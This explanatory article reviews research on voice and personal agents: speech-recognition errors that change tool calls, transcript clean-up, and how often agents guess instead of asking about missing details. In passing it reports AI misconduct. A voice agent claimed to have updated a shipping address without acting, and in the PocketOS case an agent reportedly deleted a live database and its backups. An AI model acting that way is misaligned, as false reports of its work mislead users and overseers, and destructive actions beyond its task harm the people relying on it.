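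In *Gboard's Rambler Rewrites Your Intent*, Brunelle describes mistakes Rambler made while he dictated notes to himself on dog walks. When he said "Provide citations", Rambler on one attempt wrote "(Smith, 2023)". When he dictated a reminder to work out how long he had used a piece of software, Rambler filled in about two years, though he had installed it 14 months earlier. Brunelle complains that he got no preview or comparison to help him catch such changes. This is only one user's experience. He could laugh about the invented citation because only he was going to read the notes, but an agent would have received the invented details as his own words.

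Small corrections carry some risk too, especially when the software has only the text. Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash introduced errors into 13% to 32% of its own correct transcripts when it checked them without the audio, and into 1% to 3% when it had the audio. Some of these errors only changed spelling, but one changed "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing".

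Heavy clean-up can also hide what the speaker is trying to do. In *ASR-Style Transcript Normalization Removes Useful Pragmatic Signal for Dialogue Act Classification*, Onyekwelu-Udoka and Islam (2026) trained classifiers to label the function of each remark in phone calls, meetings and call-centre conversations. Removing fillers and punctuation and standardising the wording made all five neural classifiers worse on all three sets of conversations. Removing fillers alone had mixed effects on the phone calls. The classifiers are much smaller and older than the models in current agents, but clean-up could also mislead an agent. For example, "Cancel Friday with Sam?" may be a person thinking aloud, but it reads as an order without the question mark.

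Speakers can help by planning what they say. Prepared speech reduced accuracy about half as much as casual speech did, and Hu and colleagues recommend stating the facts in order, in separate sentences. "Cancel Friday's lunch with Sam Reed. Tell him I'm sorry. Suggest a day next week" would suit an agent well, but a person hurrying through a station has little attention to spare for composing it.

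Dictation tools could save the speaker work by sending AI agents the untouched transcript along with the polished text. For a message to a friend, who has to read it, sending only the polished text makes sense. If the clean-up turned "cancel Friday with Sam, no, Thursday" into "cancel Friday and Thursday with Sam", an agent with both versions could see the "no" and ask about it before cancelling anything.

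## Misheard words that change the action

Speech recognisers are now good enough for the best voice agents to complete most simple errands. But some of the remaining mistakes do far more harm than others (a dropped "don't" is much worse than a dropped "the"), and the usual measure of accuracy counts them all equally.

### Why word error rate misleads

Word error rate is the number of words a speech recogniser substitutes, drops or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "Set the temperature to 22" and the recogniser writes "a" for "the", the rate is one in five, or 20%, and the thermostat still goes to 22. Writing "32" for "22" gives the same rate but sets the thermostat ten degrees too high. Wang, Su and Xiong (2026) use this pair of errors in *When Does an ASR Error Matter?* to introduce SpeechEvalX, a test of how recognition errors change tool calls.

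One study used 594 spoken requests from two existing benchmarks. The correct response was a tool call for 540 of them and no call for the other 54. A small agent responded correctly 82.3% of the time when given the true text. Its accuracy was 74.9%, 73.2% and 71.9% with transcripts from three speech recognisers, even though their word error rates were only 6.3% to 8.1%.

To find out which words affected the agent's accuracy, Wang and colleagues changed one word at a time in 210 of the requests. The table shows the drop in percentage points for each change. The last two columns cover the actual errors the three recognisers made across all 594 requests.

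| Kind of word | Loss from changing one | Transcripts with such an error | Share of those with a wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 25.7 | 42 | 48% |
| Number | 21.9 | 104 | 34% |
| Name | 17.1 | 128 | 29% |
| Word showing which action to take | 12.4 | 87 | 26% |
| Other value the tool needs | 9.5 | 159 | 18% |
| Function word, such as "the" | 2.9 | 201 | 9% |
| Any other word | 1.4 | 236 | 7% |

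The recognisers seldom got a negation wrong, but when they did, the agent's response was wrong nearly half the time. They got function words wrong almost five times as often, usually without consequence. (A transcript with several errors appears in several rows, so the last column doesn't isolate the effect of any one word.) When a single changed word made the response wrong, the agent most often chose the right tool but gave it a wrong value (48% of cases). In another 19%, it chose the wrong tool.

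Wang and colleagues also tried to predict which errors would spoil a response. A predictor based on little more than the number and kinds of word changes ranked a spoiled case above an unspoiled one 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding measures of meaning and the type of word raised this to 78%.

The agents in this study were small models with seven or eight billion parameters, and the speech was synthetic. A stronger agent would probably get more requests right. It might also notice that 32 degrees is an odd setting for a bedroom, but it would have no such clue if "lunch at one" were misheard as "lunch at two".

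### Real voices and stronger agents

Tests of voice agents mostly use synthetic speech. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026) reviewed 21 benchmarks that measure whether these agents complete tasks, and found that only five use real human speech. For *Talk2Agent*, Chiba, Sun and colleagues (2026) recorded 31.82 hours of human speech. A language model reworded written computer tasks as spoken requests, and volunteers read them aloud, mostly in quiet surroundings.

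On 351 desktop tasks, the stronger of two agents succeeded 61.8% of the time with the original text and 55.4% to 58.9% of the time with speech, depending on the system that converted the recording into instructions. This loss of three to six points is small for instructions that took about 12 seconds to say. The weaker agent was tested with only one recogniser, and its success rate fell from 41.7% to 36.7%.

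The command-line tasks were much harder to convey because they were full of file names and paths, and a typical recording lasted nearly two minutes. Chiba and colleagues ran the agent on synthetic versions of the recordings, because using all ten human recordings of each task would have cost ten times as much. The agent's success rate fell from 40.8% to 24.2% with Nvidia's Parakeet recogniser but stayed at 40.8% with Google's Gemini.

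Mishearing doesn't account for all of Parakeet's loss. The agent succeeded only 36.4% of the time even when it received the spoken version of each task as perfect text, with every path written out the way a person would say it. Gemini may have beaten that score by turning spoken paths back into written ones, although scores varied by two to four points between runs.

Word error rate was a poor predictor of the agent's success on the command-line tasks too. Chiba and colleagues split these tasks into 549 separate requirements, such as a particular file name, and checked which ones survived transcription. They then calculated the score that the task's own marking scheme would give for the surviving requirements. This estimate had a correlation of 0.47 with the agent's actual success, compared with 0.22 for word-level accuracy.

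### Borrowing words from the workspace

An agent can often find the correct words in a file list, on the screen or in an address book. Chiba and colleagues tested two ways of using them. Contextual biasing gives the speech recogniser a list of terms from the workspace before it transcribes, which makes it more likely to choose them. In ontology repair, a language model corrects punctuation and technical terms after transcription, but only where the workspace supports the change.

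The table shows success rates on the command-line tasks. The last row covers 15 tasks that the researchers chose in advance because their workspaces held the most relevant material.

| Recogniser and tasks | Neither | Words supplied first | Terms corrected afterwards | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, all 60 tasks | 40.8% | 43.2% | 37.3% | 38.7% |
| Parakeet, all 60 tasks | 24.2% | 25.3% | 25.3% | 25.0% |
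| Parakeet, 15 selected tasks | 40.6% | 34.0% | 52.5% | 50.1% |

Correcting terms after transcription greatly helped a weak recogniser when the workspace contained the words it had missed. It made almost no difference to Parakeet across all the tasks, and it made Gemini's results worse. When a transcript is already good, correction has few errors to fix and many chances to introduce new ones, as happened when text-only correctors broke correct transcripts. On the desktop tasks, correction added less than one point. Supplying words before transcription had no consistent effect on any of the tasks.

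Partly correcting a transcript often didn't help the agent complete the task. Across 50 of the command-line tasks, correcting terms in Parakeet's transcripts raised the share of task value that survived transcription from 33% to 55%, but the agent's success rate stayed at about 23%. If a task needs three file names and the correction restores only two, the agent may still fail.

When someone asks an agent to arrange lunch, the workspace is her contacts and calendar. The agent could use them to correct "Sam read" to "Sam Reed". They are less useful for telling "Sam" from "Pam" if she knows both, since either name would fit, and the agent can't use them to restore a missing "don't".

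### Names, numbers and codes

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 voice systems on 213 simulated calls to an airline, a healthcare personnel office and an IT help desk. Seven of the systems were pipelines, in which a recogniser writes a transcript and a text model acts on it. Across these pipelines, accuracy on names, dates and codes correlated strongly (0.93) with the share of tasks completed. Pipelines that got fewer than 70% of these details right completed 37% of their tasks, while the others completed 60%. The sample is small, and the pipelines differed in their text models as well as their recognisers, so mishearing may not explain the whole gap.

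*τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) largely isolates mishearing from other difficulties. In most of its 200 test calls, the agent had to obtain one missing detail, such as an email address, and save it exactly. The simulated caller spelled things out on request and corrected any mistake the agent read back. A text agent completed all 200. Voice agents initially got the detail wrong in 42% to 69% of cases. When they checked a wrong detail, they corrected it only 24% to 37% of the time, and often repeated the error or invented a replacement.

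The agents got 60% of dates right under all three test conditions (ordinary, noisy, and full of interruptions), compared with 30% of people's names, 8% of email addresses and 2% of medicines. Dates follow a fixed pattern, which rules out most mishearings.

When Ray and Barres told the agents to ask the caller to spell the detail, and then to read it back, correct it and only then save it, success in ordinary conditions rose by 15 to 37 points, but the calls took 21 to 28 seconds longer. Even with these instructions, success depended a good deal on luck. One system completed about 75% of the calls on each of three identical runs, but only 103 of the 200 calls succeeded all three times.

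An agent with access to someone's contacts has an easier job than these agents, because it can match "Sam" against a short list instead of spelling the name from scratch. It loses this advantage when the user mentions someone who isn't on the list, or dictates an address or a booking reference.

*SpeechGym* (2026) compared the same tasks in speech and text, and found wrong values in 32% of spoken runs and 2% of written ones. Typically the tool rejected the wrong value, and the agent repeated the same call until it ran out of steps. This is frustrating, but the mistaken action doesn't go through. If the recogniser turns "Sam" into the name of another real contact, however, the tool accepts it.

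### Noise, accents and other people talking

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice models in live conversation, where both sides can talk at once. Simulated customers with synthetic voices phoned a shop, an airline and a telecoms company with a total of 278 problems, and a call counted as a success only if the company's records ended up correct. In text, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 85%. Three voice models from Google, OpenAI and xAI solved 31% to 51% with clear audio and American accents, and 26% to 38% with noise, varied accents and interruptions.

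The researchers then added these difficulties one at a time to the 114 shopping calls.

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear audio | 45% | 71% | 48% | 55% |
| With noise | 40% | 67% | 46% | 51% |
| With varied accents | 44% | 60% | 30% | 44% |
| With interruptions and asides | 33% | 57% | 52% | 47% |
| With everything | 30% | 45% | 39% | 38% |

Noise did the least harm on average. Accents lowered the score of xAI's model by 18 points and Google's by only one, so a spoken instruction that is safe with one company's agent could be risky with another's. The accents came from synthetic voices, so the exact figures are uncertain.

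Of the conditions tested, interruptions and asides are the most like speech from a person doing two things at once. The simulated callers coughed, murmured "mm-hmm", and said things like "hold on" to somebody else. Google's and xAI's models correctly ignored these sounds a little over half the time, while OpenAI's ignored them 6% of the time.

A voice agent may do harm by acting on a stranger's words, whereas answering a cough is harmless. *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (2026) describes a request to send a package to fifteen Oak Street. Noise might make the agent hear "fifty". A bystander might also say "fifty" about something else, and the agent might take this as the user's correction, even though it heard both numbers correctly. Noise can also hide the start of a real correction, so that the agent acts on a request the user hasn't finished.

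Models that process sound directly seem to handle poor conditions better than pipelines do. Bogavelli and colleagues tested both types on simulated callers with a French accent in a noisy coffee shop. Average task completion fell by 19 points for the pipelines and by no more than five for the direct-audio models. In quiet conditions, the best system of each type completed about 74% of tasks. The difference therefore matters more for an agent used on the move than for one used at a desk.

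### Failures that better hearing wouldn't fix

In *From Text to Voice*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) turned 313 written requests for tool calls into synthetic speech to compare each model's performance on the same requests in text and speech. For three models, speech lowered the score by only 1.8 to 4.8 points.

They then looked at the requests that a model had handled correctly in text but not in speech. The largest group had wrong or incomplete values, as one would expect from mishearing, and made up 40% to 57% of these cases, depending on the model. But in 26% to 37% of cases, the model made the wrong decision about whether to use a tool. Speech seems to affect what a model decides to do as well as which words it hears correctly.

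A second set of 300 requests tested only that decision. The open model Qwen3-Omni recognised 92.7% of the spoken requests that needed a tool call, but only 43.9% of those that didn't. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 was better balanced, at 85.2% and 73.1%. Both models were more likely to make an unnecessary tool call than to miss a necessary one, which is the wrong bias for an agent listening to someone thinking aloud.

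Vague wording lowered Qwen3-Omni's score about 14 times as much as speech did. When Laskar and colleagues had language models reword the written requests to make them ambiguous, Qwen3-Omni's score fell from 62.2% to 37.6%, and that of a text model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, fell from 75.9% to 61.0%. The comparison is slightly unfair because some of the reworded requests may have left out details that no agent could recover, although hurried people leave out such details too.

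Ray and colleagues also found many failures that had little to do with hearing. They examined 91 failed calls, some involving tasks that text models could do and the rest involving tasks that most of the voice models could do with clear audio. They blamed the voice agent for 77 of the failures. The agent's first serious error was faulty reasoning in 29 calls, faulty transcription in 26, and making something up in 12. One agent told a customer "I've updated your shipping address" without having made any tool call. The researchers point out that a text model can think for as long as it needs, while a voice model has to keep the conversation going.

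Transcription errors were especially damaging when the agent had to confirm the customer's identity first, as many calls required. Agents misheard names and email addresses even when customers spelled them letter by letter, and then couldn't do anything else the customers had asked for.

### How the newest systems do

Voice models have improved so quickly that the March results already look old. Sierra, the company behind the test, reports in its post *𝜏-voice* that the best voice score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. By late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* listed these results on a newer version of the test, τ-Voice 2.0. The simple errands in the last column come from a separate test with human participants.

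| System | Customer-service calls resolved | Simple errands with the right final tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1.1 | 82.8% | 93.0% |
| Gemini 4 Live | 75.0% | 90.8% |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra) | 74.5% | 88.3% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 71.6% | 94.8% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 38.8% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 30.1% | 94.6% |

The best score on this leaderboard is now more than twice that of GPT-Realtime-1.5, the OpenAI model that Ray and colleagues tested in March. The 82.8% score does not show that the gap with GPT-5's 85% in text has closed, because testers use different methods. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that Artificial Analysis gave an earlier Grok model 52.1%, while Sierra gave it 67%. Artificial Analysis also ran GPT-Live-1 with some extra instructions and a slightly different simulated caller.

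The errands are closer to what people ask of a personal agent. Artificial Analysis has participants complete a scenario, such as booking a dental appointment, by talking to two unnamed models, and counts how often the final tool call is correct. Gemini 3.8 Live does very well on this test but resolves less than a third of the customer-service calls, so a model can do poorly on long, complicated calls and still handle short ones well.

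For the systems in the table, 5 to 12 of every 100 errands still ended without the right action. The participants were also paying attention and could correct the agent as they went, unlike someone who dictates an instruction once and then pockets the phone.

### Sounds that should change the action

Even a perfect transcript can omit something important. Suppose a customer tells a power company to disconnect the supply on Friday while a medical monitor beeps in the background. The transcript would include the request but not the beeping. Under British rules for energy suppliers, the company should hold off because someone in the house may depend on the equipment.

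In *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, Mangla (2026) built a test called VoxParity from 183 scenarios in which the words stay fixed while the sound changes. In almost every case, the change in sound also changes the correct tool call. In one scenario, a child's voice places a bet. In another, a faint mayday comes through under a routine radio check. In a third, noise covers the name of a drug, and the agent should ask the caller to repeat it. It should do the same if a station announcement covers a friend's name.

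Mangla tested 28 systems that receive sound directly. They carried out the routine request 41% of the time when the sound called for caution, and were needlessly cautious 12% of the time when it didn't. The test's design explains some of this imbalance, since the words always point to the routine action. A pipeline that read only transcripts carried out the routine request 58% of the time, so hearing the caller helped a little.

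A system might also do well by luck or by being generally cautious. Mangla therefore measured how much each system's choices improved when it heard the call instead of only reading the words, and compared this with the change in the transcript-only pipeline. Of the 23 systems that could take this test, 11 did significantly better than the pipeline, including only one of the seven commercial models for live conversation.

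The leading systems mostly recognised the sounds but failed to act on them. All four identified the medical monitor, but three scheduled the disconnection and none applied the hold. In another scenario, a shopper who is offered an extra warranty says sarcastically, "Oh absolutely, add that on." All four recognised the sarcasm but began the sign-up anyway. Mangla estimates that perfect hearing would raise these systems' scores by 4 points, while perfect decisions would raise them by 28.

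About 20 volunteers played the same scenarios as a game. They carried out the routine request 18% of the time when they should have been cautious, and were needlessly cautious 21% of the time. Their results are only roughly comparable with the systems' because the volunteers were told that the caller's voice mattered but weren't shown the rules that the systems had. Most of the voices were synthetic, although listeners picked out the intended cue 78% of the time. Some of the "correct" actions are debatable, such as opening a hardship review because a caller sobs while offering to pay a debt.

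When a scenario stated a rule for what a sound means, the four leading systems beat the transcript-only pipeline by 33 points on emotional cues. Without a stated rule, they showed no gain. Personal agents rarely have such rules, and a hurried user's feelings are seldom dramatic. The four systems acted on the words alone in 6% of cases where they had recognised panic, gasping or other acute alarm, but in 52% of cases where they had recognised something quieter, such as confusion or resignation. A person who says "cancel Friday with Sam" in a doubtful voice may well want the agent to check first, but the agent will probably cancel without asking.

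## How often agents guess when information is missing

Even a perfect transcript of "cancel fri w sam, tell him sry" leaves out that the Friday plan is lunch. The agent has to notice the gap and then find the missing detail, ask for it or guess. Tests since late 2025 suggest that most agents guess far more often than they ask, though this depends heavily on the model, the software that runs it and what the user left out.

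### One burger order, four levels of clarity

*AmbiBench* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested phone agents on 240 tasks in 25 apps, with instructions at four levels of clarity. For example, a user might want a Filet-O-Fish meal from McDonald's with a medium Coke Zero and no ice. A detailed instruction gives the whole order and the steps for placing it in the app, while a standard one gives only the order. An incomplete instruction names only the Filet-O-Fish meal, and an ambiguous one is "Order a hamburger meal." GPT-5 simulated the user, who knew the full order and could supply whatever the incomplete and ambiguous instructions left out.

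AutoGLM, an agent that can't ask questions, completed 65.2% of the tasks with detailed instructions and none of those with ambiguous ones. Fairy, an agent that can ask, was less skilled at operating apps, but it completed 26.2% of the tasks with incomplete instructions. Across all four levels of instruction, Fairy beat AutoGLM by 40.4% to 35.4%. The researchers then switched off Fairy's ability to ask and retested it on the tasks it had completed from incomplete instructions, and it failed every one.

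AutoGLM scored zero partly because of how the test was designed. Whenever an instruction left out a detail, Sun and colleagues had the user want something other than the app's default. If the default drink was Coke, the user wanted Coke Zero, so an agent that accepted the defaults would always fail. In real life, many people who don't mention a drink will be happy with the default.

Some agents that could ask questions hardly ever did. One of them, Qwen3-VL, recovered only 2.4% of the missing details on average by asking, and even Fairy recovered only 17.7%. These models are now old, and several were small, so the percentages are a poor guide to the agents people use in late 2026.

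### What recent agents do

*AM-Bench* covers much newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. It tests each of five models with four harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that assembles its context and runs its tools.

Each of the 48 computer tasks had seven versions. One was complete, and the other six left the goal, the context or a constraint either ambiguous or missing. In one task, the complete instruction was to report the number of lines in a file. When the goal was ambiguous, the instruction was to provide a suitable summary, and when the goal was missing, the instruction identified the file but not what to produce.

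Nobody answered the agents' questions, but the researchers estimated how well the agents would have done with answers. For every run in which an agent asked a question, they replaced the result with that agent's average result on the complete version.

| Instruction | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Did both, if someone had answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
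| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Answering the agents' questions would have raised their average success rate on the six unclear versions from 20% to 29%. This is far below the 76.5% for complete instructions, mainly because the agents seldom asked. The estimate is generous, since it assumes that asking about one detail would have recovered all the missing information.

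The largest gain, 24 points, was for missing goals. An agent that stopped to ask for the goal got no reply and was counted as a failure, which is partly why missing information looked so much worse than ambiguity. If their questions had been answered, agents would have done better with a missing goal than with an ambiguous one. An agent can hardly overlook a missing goal, but a phrase like "a suitable summary" gives it enough to start work on the wrong thing.

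Answers would have helped least with missing constraints, adding only about three points. An agent has little reason to ask about a rule that nobody has mentioned. Suppose the walker is skipping lunch for a job interview that she wants to keep secret. If the interview is in her calendar, the agent could cancel the right event, apologise to the right Sam and give the interview as her excuse. Users who forget to mention a rule do see it broken in this way, so agents are marked down for breaking rules they never saw, even though this may seem unfair.

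The harness had more influence than the model on how often agents asked. With three of the harnesses, agents asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs on unclear instructions. With the fourth, NullClaw, the same five models asked in 26.6%. Switching from the OpenClaw harness to NullClaw raised the success rate of DeepSeek's V4 Pro by 8.6 points but lowered that of GPT-5.6 Sol by 8.1.

Performance on complete instructions did not predict performance on unclear ones. The two GPT-5.6 models performed best when the instructions were complete and worst when they were unclear. The same unclear instruction could also succeed on one attempt and fail on another. With OpenAI's Codex harness, agents succeeded at least once in three attempts on 36.1% of the unclear instructions, but succeeded all three times on only 9.7%.

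Many of the AM-Bench failures were unfinished tasks, which do less harm than wrong actions. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* measures wrong actions in server and software maintenance. Depending on the agent, 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted affected the wrong target or went further than necessary. These rates are high partly because only two of the 32 versions of each task's instruction made both the action and its target fully clear. The agents also ran with confirmations switched off.

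### Which omissions matter

An omission does no harm if the agent can work out the missing detail. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted omissions by their effects. They took instructions for office work, programming and the use of online tools, had a language model delete one or two details from each, and ran agents several times on the edited instructions. They called an omission "outcome-critical" if the agents always failed, "divergent" if the results varied, and "benign" if the agents always succeeded.

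Of 233 deletions from the office instructions, 146 were fatal, 54 unpredictable and 15 harmless. Pu and colleagues discarded the other 18, which turned the instruction into a different but workable one, as when "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users". Real users' omissions are probably fatal less often, because the researchers favoured deleting details that looked important and hard to guess.

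They then gave five models a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The table shows average results for 100 instructions that involved online tools. A task counts as a success if the agent completed it in at least one of three attempts.

| Omission | Full instruction | Detail missing, no questions | Detail missing, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 95% | 10% | 63% |
| Unpredictable | 97% | 65% | 73% |
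| Harmless | 97% | 94% | 94% |

The 10% simply reflects how the researchers defined a fatal omission. The recovery to 63% is more informative, as is the finding that asking about harmless omissions brought no gain. An ideal agent would ask about every fatal omission and no harmless ones, but it has to tell them apart before it acts.

The models differed widely in how often they asked questions. On these instructions, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 97% of attempts, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 50%. On programming tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and gained 22 points from its questions, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked and gained nothing. Most of these rates are far above those in AM-Bench, perhaps because the agents had a tool for asking questions. Models that asked more also asked more needless questions. A language model that reviewed the conversations judged that GPT-5.2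 had asked too much in 38% of the attempts where it asked questions.

In one experiment, Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was very busy and that it should interrupt only if a guess would lead to a factual failure. It asked 124 questions over 300 attempts, compared with 186 with no note and 266 when the note said that the user was waiting to answer.

The agent made less progress on the tasks when it asked fewer questions. Asking questions raised the average share of each task that it got right by 16.7 points with the busy user, 23.3 with no note and 25.6 with the waiting user. The gain per question was about the same with the busy user as with no note, so the warning made the agent ask fewer questions without making them much more useful. An agent that knows its user is in a hurry may therefore guess more often about things that matter.

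Agents can fail more often when a detail is vague than when it is missing. In one office task, the original instruction asked for spreadsheet headers in a particular sky blue. Pu and colleagues could delete the colour or replace it with "a specific shade of blue" or "an appropriate color". With Gemini 3 Flash, agents succeeded on 29.6% of the office instructions after deletions and 19.2% after vague replacements. The researchers suggest that vague references such as "the file" lead agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, while a deletion is easier to notice.

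This seems to contradict AM-Bench, where missing information lowered success more than ambiguity did. The results may differ because of what the agents could look up. Pu and colleagues changed only the instruction, so when a file name was deleted from it, an agent could still find the name by listing the folder. In AM-Bench, the researchers could also change what the tools revealed. The walker's "sam" resembles a vague replacement because it appears to fully identify the person she means.

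### When only the user knows

*MobileWorld* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has 201 tasks, including 45 that no agent could complete without asking the user. In one, the user wants to email "Hello" to Kevin, whose address appears nowhere on the phone. The task writers made sure that the missing detail wasn't stored elsewhere on the device, so the results don't show how often an agent could have found it in the user's records.

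GPT-5 completed 62.2% of these tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 37.8% and Gemini 3 Pro 24.4%. Gemini did best of the three on the 116 tasks that needed only ordinary taps and typing on a phone, completing 55.6% compared with 54.0% for GPT-5 and 47.8% for Claude. But on tasks where a question was essential, Gemini asked an average of only 0.36 questions per task, compared with 1.11 for GPT-5. Gemini therefore asked questions in at most 36% of those tasks.

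All three models date from 2025. With 45 tasks, each task accounts for more than two percentage points, but the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini is 17 tasks, which is too large to be explained by one or two lucky guesses. An agent can be very good at carrying out instructions and still be bad at noticing when they are incomplete.

### Recognising ambiguity but answering anyway

Models often recognize that a question is ambiguous when asked, but rarely seek clarification on their own. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. When the researchers asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models identified about 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When the researchers asked the questions themselves, the models nearly always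 answered. Even the models that sought clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

Su and Cardie suspect that training is the cause, because it rewards responses that people rate as helpful, and people may prefer getting an answer to being asked a question. Their results suggest that models sometimes recognise ambiguity without mentioning it, but the gap between what they recognise and what they mention is probably smaller than measured. Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so part of their success at spotting ambiguous questions came from applying the label too readily. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, recognising about 90% of the clear questions but only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous ones. The models were also answering trivia, where a wrong guess does little harm, and none was newer than GPT-4.1.

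When the researchers gave the models relevant passages from Wikipedia, average accuracy on the ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%, but the models asked for clarification even less often and were no better at recognising ambiguity. Su and Cardie suggest that the models treated the passages as a sign that the question was answerable. If calendar entries have the same effect on an agent, finding a Friday meeting with Sam could make it more confident in its reading, even though the entry doesn't show which event the walker meant.

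When the models explained why a question was ambiguous, they cited shared names more often than people did, and unclear scope less often. An agent with the same habit might notice that there are two Sams but overlook that the walker could want to cancel either one Friday event or two.

A newer model, GPT-5.4, did somewhat better when writing research reports, but only when a lot of information was missing. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, researchers removed the scope, the technical terms and the user's preferences from three sets of research questions. With all of these removed, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of runs, depending on the set. With only the scope removed, it asked in fewer than 2%. In most runs it showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing, and two smaller agents built for research asked even less often.

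The resulting reports gave readers little warning that the agent had guessed. One question was about using the drug tranexamic acid to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the mention of surgery was removed, one of the smaller agents wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score for covering what the user wanted fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Across the tests, however, the cited sources supported the claims about as well as before, so a reader who checked the footnotes would have found support for the claims even though the report answered a different question.

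Agents that stated an assumption and went ahead did no better than agents that didn't notice the missing information, and in three of four comparisons their reports lost more quality. Agents may just be more likely to notice the worst gaps, so this isn't clear evidence against OpenAI's advice to state an assumption and proceed. The experiments also didn't test whether users would correct a stated assumption.

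*CLEAT* (2026), another method for training models to ask, produced an agent that sought clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions in one test.

### From removed details to real omissions

Most of these figures describe instructions that the researchers had made unclear on purpose. The walker would rather know how many of her own instructions will go wrong. For errors caused by missing information, that depends on two numbers:

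share misread = (share that lack a needed detail) × (share of those on which the agent guesses wrong).

If one in ten of a user's instructions lacks a needed detail, and the agent guesses wrong on 60% of those, it misreads 6% of all the user's instructions. If only one in fifty lacks a needed detail, it misreads 1.2%. The tests give some idea of how often agents guess wrong, but not of how often instructions lack a needed detail, which must vary a good deal from person to person.

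The second number is probably too high as well. People mostly leave out details they think the listener can fill in, whereas the researchers often removed details because agents couldn't fill them in. Some failures in these tests also aren't misreadings, since an agent can understand an instruction and still get stuck in an app.

In other ways, the tests are too easy. The simulated users in AmbiBench, LHAW and MobileWorld always replied and knew exactly what they wanted, but real users may not. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), a study of people watching agents use websites, found that participants often didn't state a preference until they saw the agent go against it. It gives the example of someone who asks for toothpaste and thinks of the brand only when the agent picks a different one. A question at the start might have helped, but only if it was about brands.

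The research-report study did begin with real omissions. For two weeks, three junior researchers put their own questions to a research agent and reworded them until they were satisfied. They reworded 203 questions and added information to 176 of them. In these cases, the first attempt had lacked a limit on the scope in 45%, a precise term in 37% and a preference about the answer in 33%. Three researchers are a very small sample, and the figures leave out every question that succeeded the first time. But the results show that people with time to think also leave out things the agent needs.

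### Evidence from actual use

The closest thing to a field study is *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on public projects. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Its users interrupted it, corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure on 50.2% of their prompts.

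A developer who reports a crash may be objecting to a bug in code that otherwise did what was asked, so the 50% figure doesn't show that the agent misread half of its instructions. The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal but corrects the agent's work in detail, and a language model rated 87.5% of the sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success. The share of misreadings could also be higher than 50%, because users can't object to mistakes they haven't noticed. The 3% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many turns called for a question. The developers had also chosen to share their sessions, and they were working on code, so the findings may not apply to someone texting an assistant on the way to a train.

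Interviews and incident reports help explain what goes wrong and are useful for designing safeguards, but they don't give a rate because they don't count the instructions that went well. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), one user complained that the coding tool Cursor "just takes your command as law" and doesn't really ask for clarification, and several others made similar complaints. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* describes a 2026 case at a company called PocketOS, where an agent on a task meant for a test system reportedly deleted the live database and its backups. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) includes survey questions about failures people have experienced and how they recovered.

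No field study appears to have measured how agents' misreadings vary with the user's device, the length of the message or the user's distraction. Companies that run agents could start by comparing how often people correct them after short and long messages, or on phones and computers. They would have to compare similar tasks, since people use the two devices for different things. They would also need to ask some users what they had meant, because a user whose apology went to the wrong Sam may never complain to the agent.

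## Whether a user's history can replace a question

Most of the agents that did badly on incomplete instructions had no information about the person giving them. A personal agent can search the walker's calendar, old messages and past bookings, and people who favour inferring over asking expect it to find many of the answers it needs there.

A user's history can replace a question if it settles the missing detail. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a test from Ohio State University and Apple, calls such details "inferable" and those that only the user can supply "ask-only". In its main example, a user says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". Her past reservations show which restaurant she means, so asking which one would waste her time. They don't show when she wants to eat tomorrow or how many people are coming, so the agent has to ask.

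The walker's message has both kinds of gap. If she has offered a new date every time she cancelled on a friend, the agent can reasonably infer that she wants to offer one now. But records of earlier Fridays don't show which of this Friday's events she wants to cancel.

Real histories are often less clear than the ones Ning and colleagues used in their test. A user who has booked a table for two every week for a year probably wants the same tomorrow, but may not. The researchers avoided such cases by having reviewers edit each history until it supported one clear preference, so their test shows how agents handle the easier cases.

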